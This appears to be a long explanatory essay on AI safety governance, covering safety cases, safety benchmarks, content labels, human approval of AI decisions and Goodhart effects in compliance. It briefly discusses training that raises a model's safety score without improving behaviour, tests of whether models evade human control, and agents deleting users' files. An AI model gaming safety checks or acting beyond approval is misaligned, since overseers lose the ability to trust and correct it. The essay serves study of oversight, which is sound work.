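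One criticism of alignment safety cases is that they concentrate on the decision to release a model. In aviation, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. The aircraft is safe to fly because they reduced its hazards at each stage, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. An alignment safety case may instead argue that a finished model is safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any. That argument depends heavily on how likely the tests were to reveal dangerous behaviour if it existed.

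Safety cases can also leave out serious harms. One influential framework for AI safety cases, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, defines a catastrophe by losses such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues point out that a model could cause serious harm well below that level, for instance by flattering users in ways that damage their mental health. A reader who sees that a model has a safety case might assume the case covers such harms.

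Feakins and colleagues also question whether AI safety cases deserve the reputation of those used in nuclear power and aviation, which advocates often mention. If AI developers don't carry over the methods used in those industries, the industries' history is no reason to trust AI safety cases. The critics warn that these could become "paper safety", in which people write documents mainly to confirm what they have already decided.

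Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases more generally. Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing one harms researchers' thinking because it makes them look for reasons why a model is safe, and that they would do better to collect evidence. Bowen and colleagues interpreted British military standards to mean that testing can stop once a developer has presented a single compelling case.

Feakins and colleagues defend the method against both objections, arguing that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development and that engineers keep evaluating military equipment until it leaves service. They consider Bowen and colleagues' reading of the standards close to a straw man. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety engineers already address one-sided arguments by searching for "defeaters", doubts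 that would undermine the argument if they proved correct.

The replies describe how people ought to write safety cases, but they are weaker evidence of how AI companies will write them when a product launch depends on the outcome. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence were also supposed to follow a sound method. Habli and colleagues count confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among the credible criticisms of safety cases.

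Even an honest safety case can give a misleading impression of certainty. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI system could not give much help to cyberattackers. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true for the conclusion to follow. If each is true with probability c, independently of the others, the probability that all seven are true is c⁷. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader therefore needs

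c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993,

or 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each one, which may sound high, confidence in the conclusion is only about 70%.

A complete safety case has many more than seven components, so the problem would normally get worse. Barrett and colleagues note that developers could reduce it by supporting a claim with several different lines of argument, so that a single mistake would not undermine the claim. They also found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence. They still recommend trying, because the attempt exposes weak points, and they want people from outside the company to search for flaws.

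### What safety benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether benchmarks described as safety tests measure anything different from general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined the results of ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests into a single ability score, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it.

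Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability, including scores on well-known tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics. A developer could raise its scores on these tests simply by training a more capable model, then present the increase as progress in safety. Scores on several tests of bias, however, had little connection with capability, and more capable models tended to look more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

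A benchmark can still be useful when its scores are closely connected with ability. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes may well be safer for answering medical questions. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence about a different property, such as whether the model would deceive its users. A very capable model could know the right answers to ethics questions and still behave badly. The study covered models available in 2024, so the individual correlations may have changed.

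Training can also improve a model's safety score without improving the behaviour the score is meant to measure. *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an example from an effort to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. One test put the models in fictional dilemmas. When the researchers trained a model directly on similar dilemmas, its test score improved, but its results on separate audits did not. Anyone who saw only the test score would have thought the model had become safer in general.

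In the earlier calculation, this kind of training raises b, the share of unsafe systems that pass, without reducing the share of systems that are unsafe. Developers can do this without intending to cheat, because when they find a failure, they naturally want to train the model on similar examples.

In the same research, however, training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training cases were quite different from the test. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. So some training does carry over to new situations, and a second evaluation, unlike anything in the training, can help to identify it. A rule that requires a good score on one published benchmark gives developers no reason to run that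 second evaluation.

### Testing a model without its setting

A benchmark normally tests a model before anyone knows how customers will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "upstream" safety work. It covers questions such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. In traditional, "downstream" safety engineering, engineers assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

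The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that upstream tests can be a poor measure of misuse. Their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the criminal doesn't have to show the model that page, so the model could refuse every phishing request only by refusing to write emails.

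A model could therefore pass a test of whether it refuses openly criminal requests and still be just as useful to a careful criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also suggest having outside groups find out what attackers could do with a model. A developer has little reason to search hard for misuse it can't prevent, because if it found any, it would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

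They allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends, and they don't consider work on models useless. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements don't help developers choose between them. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both would reject a rule that treats a good result on a model test as proof that every product built on the model is safe.

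Khlaaf and Myers West argue that armed forces risk making this mistake. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of borrowing terms from safety engineering and giving them weaker meanings. For example, "red-teaming" originally meant staging a realistic attack to see how well an organisation could detect and respond to it, but AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials who know the older meanings will assume that an AI system has met military standards when it has not.

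Traditionally, society or a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then use a safety case to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework instead derived a safety target from the safety case. A developer that sets the target while writing the safety case can choose a target that its system already meets.

Safety Integrity Levels, an established scale for systems that must work when something goes wrong, limit how often a system may fail when needed. The lowest level allows it to fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. A model that answered 95% of benchmark questions correctly would reach only the lowest level, even if the questions perfectly matched the situations it would meet in use.

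Khlaaf and Myers West say the US Defense Department has already favoured the newer approach. It set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models for military use. The task force concentrated on what the models could do, and the department then replaced it with a unit for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and Myers West believe that ordinary military safety procedures would easily have exposed the models' weaknesses, including new ways for an enemy to attack the systems around them.

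Their evidence shows that the terms and procedures have changed. To show that the change made the armed forces less safe, someone would need to find a system they adopted after a weak evaluation that a traditional assessment would have stopped. Traditional methods also have limits. Feakins and colleagues note long-standing doubts among safety engineers about Safety Integrity Levels, and expect many numerical methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as large AI models. If nobody can produce a trustworthy failure rate for such a model, the cautious response is to keep it out of jobs that require one.

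### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels on AI-generated pictures and text are meant to help people decide what to trust, but they may also affect how much people trust anything unlabelled. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that half of 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-generated and the site labels 60% of those. It labels 300 pictures and leaves 700 unlabelled, of which 200 are AI-generated. An unlabelled picture then has a 29% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50% if the site used no labels.

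People are therefore right to trust unlabelled pictures somewhat more. But if they treat a missing label as proof that a picture is real, they will be wrong about 200 pictures. Those 200 may also be the most harmful, because someone who wants to deceive people has a reason to avoid or remove the label.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found a response of this kind to warnings about false news. In the first of two experiments, with 5,271 participants, one group saw warnings on some of the false headlines and another saw no warnings. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but the group that saw warnings also rated the unmarked headlines, including false ones, as more accurate than the other group did. A second experiment, with 1,568 participants, found the same pattern in which headlines people would consider sharing.

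Unlike those warnings, an AI label describes how a headline was made, and an AI-generated headline can be true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants judged labeled headlines less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

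Together, the experiments suggest that AI labels could make people doubt accurate AI-generated items and trust misleading unlabelled items too much. The evidence for the first effect is direct, but the evidence for the second comes from experiments on fact-checking warnings. AI labels may affect trust in unlabelled items less than those warnings do, because an AI label doesn't imply that anyone has checked the facts.

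Pennycook and colleagues also found a way to prevent the problem. When they marked some true headlines as verified, people no longer placed extra trust in the unmarked ones, and even trusted them slightly less. A website could similarly mark both photographs whose origin it has confirmed and pictures it knows to be AI-generated. Visitors would then have a reason to treat an unmarked picture as unchecked.

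## Requirements for human approval of AI decisions

Developers do most tests before a system goes into service. Many AI rules also require a person to supervise the system or approve its decisions once it is in use. This person can prevent harm by stopping a mistake in time. But reviewers may miss mistakes, or receive so many requests that the wait for approval becomes dangerous.

### What the rules require

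Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

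Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to approve individual decisions only when a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Article 14 from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

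A 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition for some purposes, but only if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the policies that use the word. Under these policies, reviewers are generally expected to have the competence and authority to overrule the machine.

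The European and American rules share an assumption that people with the power to overrule a machine will do so at the right times. They need to correct it when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. Reviewers correct a share c of its errors and spoil a share s of its right answers. Review then changes the share of correct decisions by

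(1 − a)c − as,

which is positive only if

c/s > a/(1 − a).

If the system is right 95% of the time, human review reduces the number of mistakes only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. This threshold treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they often aren't. Wrongly stopping an AI agent from deleting files causes a delay, while wrongly letting it proceed may lose the files for good. In such cases, a reviewer below the threshold could still make the system safer.

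### Reviewers who miss the errors

Green surveyed 41 policies from many countries on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that research supports none of these approaches. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them. Discretion can make matters worse, as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct.

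Green also cites a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Most of the research available to Green concerned older kinds of software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an AI agent that writes computer programs. Each of the 36 participants completed six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the participants knew that these covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

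The checking did some good, since all 71 defects would have gone through without a reviewer. The danger is the reviewers' confidence, because they would usually have told a manager who asked that the code was sound. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

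The participants were more alert just after seeing the agent fail. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they did one trouble-free task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the drop suggests that a reliable system may be harder to supervise than one that regularly goes wrong.

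Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check the work of an agent that browses the web. The new screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In a test with 12 people, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. They found errors faster with the new screen, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 on the old screen.

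Training people to be wary of AI does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice. About 70% of the participants looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

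The result matters for Article 14, which relies partly on awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. The effort required to correct an AI is one such cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

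Reviewers may also fail to stop discrimination. In an experiment by the European Commission (2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one programmed to be fair. The Commission concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people correct an AI model's errors with and without seeing its answers. The experiment collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three people counted as the human verdict. Without seeing the model's answers, people were right on 36.7% (about 500) of the roughly 1,370 questions that the model got wrong.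 When they could see up to three candidate answers from the model, this fell to 20.6% (about 280).

With the assistance, people were also more accurate on the questions the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. The overall figure therefore doesn't show the loss of corrections. There was a similar loss with a second form of assistance, which used another model. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the difference.

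Their data also show that human judgement can lower accuracy. The model was right on 65.3% of the questions. Using the unaided human verdict instead every time would have corrected the model's errors on 12.7% of all the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.5%, a net loss of 2.8 percentage points. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would have reached 78%, but none of the methods the researchers tried for making that choice worked consistently.

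Many other experiments fit this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the team's 2024 analysis, combinations gained 0.46 when the person was better at the task and lost 0.54 when the AI was.

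These experiments cover many kinds of collaboration, few of which resemble a legal duty to approve decisions. They still suggest that a reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre system could worsen those of a very good one. The same risk follows from the formula, because the required ratio of corrections to spoiled answers rises steeply as the system becomes more accurate.

However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The doctors and bank staff in the newer experiments were professionals, but they too worked on experimental cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most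 experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and so reveal little about how people supervise AI at work.

Oversight improved results in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used the AI's confidence to decide how to combine human and AI ratings, and got better results than from either alone. Giving people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence made them better at judging when to trust it.

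### Approval as an excuse for a faulty system

Green's second criticism is that promising human review can lead an agency to adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm when it ought to improve the algorithm or do without it. Promising review is easier because it lets the agency answer the public's objections without changing the algorithm. If the reviewers then miss the algorithm's errors, more people suffer from them than if the agency had never adopted it.

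Green's main example is State of Wisconsin v. Loomis, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about the program's accuracy and fairness, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it concluded that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the scores are useless if they are not allowed to change any sentence, and that if they do change sentences, the court's concerns about accuracy and fairness still apply.

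Human review also affects who takes the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system all blamed the officers. The police chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and that the investigation had been sloppy. The chief has also admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

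Whether a review requirement backfires in this way depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even a poor reviewer may catch some errors. If it would have left the decision to people, the requirement has introduced a new source of error. Loomis looks closer to the second situation, since the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the scores. As in the earlier pass-rate calculation, a weak check can do more harm than good by encouraging people to use a system more.

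Green's cases show that officials use human review to justify and defend faulty systems, but not how often this leaves the public worse off. He does not estimate how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't promise human review. Adopting an algorithm is also not always a mistake, since people in the experiments usually did better with AI than without it.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

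On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 driverless cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The employee gives advice but doesn't drive the car.

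*Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the incident, says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

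Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its service was new, and says the step worked in smaller outages. After the larger outage, the company began updating its software to give every car information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

A simple queue shows how quickly such a system can fail. Waymo has not published its staffing or the number of requests, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose that 20 employees each deal with one request a minute, and that 60 requests arrive each minute. After t minutes, the number waiting is

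(60 − 20)t = 40t.

After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting. The staff clear 20 a minute, so the newest must wait 600/20 = 30 minutes. Each further minute of overload adds two minutes to the wait. Even if requests fell to 10 a minute at the 15-minute mark, the staff would need another hour to clear the backlog. On an ordinary day with 10 requests a minute, the same team would be working at half its capacity, so nobody would have reason to think it too small.

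A real queue of cars would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests, but by then hundreds of cars might be standing in the road. Bryant Walker Smith also points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If a company handles each car separately, or sorts requests poorly, the delays can grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

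This is one of the clearest cases of an approval step creating a hazard, since Waymo itself says that slow responses contributed to the congestion. It is less clear how much they contributed, because the power cut had already caused gridlock and several experts suspected that cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. Nobody outside Waymo knows how often a confirmation has prevented a dangerous crossing, so the step may have made the service safer on most days and more dangerous on this one. Waiting in traffic was a poor fallback, but pulling over can also be dangerous, as it was in the 2023 Cruise collision.

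Staff could have kept up with the illustrative queue by spending 20 seconds on each request instead of a minute, but hurried reviewers are likely to miss more. People who use AI agents on their own computers face a similar choice whenever the agent asks permission to act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people who keep clicking "approve" may be tired or in a hurry, so developers shouldn't take repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

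### Conditions for approval that works

Human approval can work when reviewers have enough time, information of their own, the authority to say no and a manageable number of cases. A rule that only lists these conditions would be as hard to enforce as one that calls for "meaningful" review, so the rule should require evidence that reviewers catch errors. One way to get this evidence is to plant known errors in their normal work and measure the share they catch and the share of correct outputs they reject. These rates are c and s in the earlier formula. Occasional planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, if the drop that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a trouble-free task is real.

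Each condition can then have a test of its own:

- For time, the organisation measures the rates at the speed at which reviewers will really work. If they catch far fewer errors than they do when unhurried, it must give them fewer cases or more staff.
- For independent information, reviewers have evidence that doesn't come from the AI's own account of its work. In a sample of cases, they record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. If they catch many more errors that way, the answer is influencing them too much.
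- For authority, a reviewer can reject a decision or stop the system without asking a manager, and a drill confirms that the system obeys. Green's evidence is a reason not to set a target for rejections, because people often overrule algorithms when the algorithms are right.
- For load, a drill simulates the worst foreseeable surge, such as a citywide power cut, and the longest wait stays below a stated limit. The rule also specifies what the system does if nobody answers in time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, has suggested that Waymo hold mock disasters and invite city officials to take part.

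Green proposes that government agencies publish evidence on whether reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors, and obtain public approval, before adopting it. If the evidence shows that reviewers can't catch the errors, he thinks the agency should not use the algorithm in the decision.

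## Meeting the wording of a rule and missing its purpose

An official who approves every case without reading it obeys a rule requiring human approval but makes nobody safer. This checkbox compliance can be cynical, but people trying to do good work also do it because of how compliance is measured.

### How a measure replaces its purpose

When nobody can directly measure a rule's purpose, such as keeping software free of dangerous faults, whoever writes the rule picks a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for that purpose. A common proxy for software is coverage, the share of a program that its tests run. Managers, customers and inspectors then judge people by the proxy because they have no better figure. Once jobs and contracts depend on that figure, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do nothing to serve the rule's purpose.

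High test coverage may once have been a good proxy for care, because careful programmers test thoroughly and thorough tests exercise most of a program. When a rule demands high coverage from everyone, careless programmers reach it too, and coverage no longer distinguishes them from careful ones. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control.

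Meeting a rule's wording but missing its purpose often only wastes effort. It makes products less safe when it takes an engineer away from looking for faults, or when a good figure makes people less careful. A requirement that does no harm at a company with spare staff can therefore make products less safe at a company with none.

### Tests written to reach a coverage target

Standards for critical aircraft software require tests that reach set levels of coverage. Tools can now generate such tests automatically. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, measured how many faults these tests find.

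The strictest measure that the standards commonly require is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If a program acts only when "(a and b) and (not c or d)" is true, the tests must make the whole expression both true and false, and show that each of the four inputs can change the outcome by itself. Input d, for example, matters only when a, b and c are all true.

The researchers used seven systems: four parts of cockpit software from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, a NASA example of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. They made 250 faulty versions of each system, each with one error such as a wrong operator, and discarded the few avionics versions whose error could not have any effect. A tool then generated tests to satisfy each coverage measure. The researchers trimmed these into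 small sets that kept the same coverage, and compared each set with random tests of the same total length.

For MC/DC, the table gives the median share of planted faults that each kind of test found when checking only the program's outputs, as testers usually do.

| System | Tests generated for coverage | Random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
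| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics systems, tests written to meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) found fewer faults than random tests. The same was true of tests written for two weaker coverage measures. Across the 12 combinations of system and measure, the tests written for coverage found between 2.6% and 59.2% fewer faults. In the first part of the cockpit display, they reached 100% MC/DC coverage but missed four in five faults.

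MC/DC requires a test to exercise a piece of code, but doesn't require the effect to reach an output where a tester could see it. The tool met the requirement with very short tests that left most inputs at zero or "false". The random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input, which gave errors more chances to show. When the researchers checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the largest shortfall shrank from 59.2% to 14.6%.

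In the docking system and the infusion pump, by contrast, much of the code runs only after a particular sequence of events. Random tests seldom produce these sequences, so the coverage tests found far more of the planted faults. But the pump also came with ten real faults from an earlier version. In the pump manager, 27.3% of the random tests failed, revealing a fault, compared with 1.8% of the MC/DC tests. Many of the real faults were omissions, and coverage is measured only on code that exists. For instance, the developers had not provided for a request to start an infusion arriving together with a request to cancel it. On the alarm component's real faults, the two kinds of test did about equally well.

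This is close to a direct measurement of a backfire, because both sets of tests involve the same amount of testing. A team that switched from random tests to coverage tests on the first display component would find about 19 of every 100 planted faults instead of 36. If it instead added the coverage tests to its existing ones, it would lose only time.

Few aviation engineers would choose purely random tests, however. Experts advise them to write tests from the system's requirements and then use coverage to find code the tests have missed. Gay and colleagues tried something similar by starting with a large pool of random tests and selecting those that added coverage. The selected sets mostly did at least as well as random sets of the same size, and in the best case they found 13.1% more planted faults. Coverage was useful for checking tests produced in some other way, but much less reliable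 as a target for producing them. According to Gay and colleagues, the standard relies on testers' honesty to ensure that they write tests from the requirements first.

They also tried a stricter measure, which requires the effect of each input to reach an output. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Coverage tests now found 90.5% of the planted faults in the first display component, but most of the improvement came from larger test sets, since random sets of the same size found 83.5%. Only 40.4% of the stricter tests detected the real faults in the pump's alarms, compared with 94.4% of random ones.

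### Safety audits that find missing documents

Safety audits can go wrong in the same way as the test tool, because documents are easier to inspect than hazards. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae conclude that audits give organisations comfort instead of treating their serious safety problems. If audit criteria don't match a company's risks, the company may correct things that have little to do with its dangers.

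*Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a trial of checklists covering the protections against fatal accidents on two building projects. The client audited 12 activities and checked 144 items, of which 100 were satisfactory and 44 were not. In 40 of the 44 cases, the fault was inadequate documentation. The projects scored 69% on the study's index of protection. If the contractors had supplied the missing documents and changed nothing else on site, the score would have risen to 97%.

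The checklists used the documents where observation and interviews could not show whether a protection was adequate, so a missing certificate might mean that nobody had inspected a crane. But the score is the same whether the contractor carries out the overdue inspection or merely finds the form.

Tying pay to audit scores can strengthen the incentive to meet a rule's wording rather than its purpose. Allford's *The process safety audit* describes chemical industry audits that turn into a ritual, and rewards for individual staff and whole sites that reflect audit scores. Investigators explicitly criticised auditing after two disasters in 2005, at the Texas City refinery in the United States and the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain. A rising audit score is therefore poor evidence of falling danger, especially where managers' bonuses depend on it, though none of this establishes that the audited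 sites would have been safer without audits.

### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain AI and other automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might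 be ignoring the law. The researchers call this condition "null compliance".

The proxy in these audits is an impact ratio, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8,

a figure that American employment lawyers often use as a rough boundary for possible discrimination. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers' discretion could also explain the result, since an employer with a bad ratio had a reason to decide that the law did not apply. The ratio has limits even when an employer reports it honestly. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 while telling the employer nothing about who could do the job.

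Weak enforcement gave employers little reason to read the law strictly. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints. The city's telephone helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

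There is no evidence that the law made hiring tools more discriminatory, so it would be wrong to say it backfired. Most of the loss is probably wasted effort and missed protection. The law could do harm if employers avoid testing their tools for fear of having to publish the results, or if applicants assume the few posted audits are typical, but nobody has measured either effect.

### Compliance checkers for the EU AI Act

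Small companies often can't afford a lawyer to interpret the EU AI Act, and free online tools offer to do it for them. The most visited tool in the first study of these tools received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The user typically answers a questionnaire or talks to a chatbot, then receives a report on which parts of the Act apply. A company can then treat having the report as a substitute for complying with the Act.

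For that study, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) narrowed 45 tools to 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. They wrote six test cases, including a program that screens job applications, a customer-service chatbot, an email spam filter and a system that reads workers' emotions, which the Act prohibits. They ran all six through the eight questionnaire tools and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

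The tools mostly sorted systems into the Act's risk categories. Ten of the 12 covered prohibited uses and the definition of high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, governing data and keeping records. None of the eight questionnaires covered the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This is the first step of checkbox compliance again, since a tool can establish a category with a few questions but would need evidence from inside a company to judge how well the company manages its data.

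The reports were also hard to act on. Only four of the eight questionnaires established whether the user had developed the system or only used it, although developers and users have different duties. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is right when the facts are incomplete, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact would settle the matter. Words such as "must" and "should" appeared in 220 sentences, and 168 of these did not tell the user how to do anything, though many of the 168 were still useful because they stated a legal duty.

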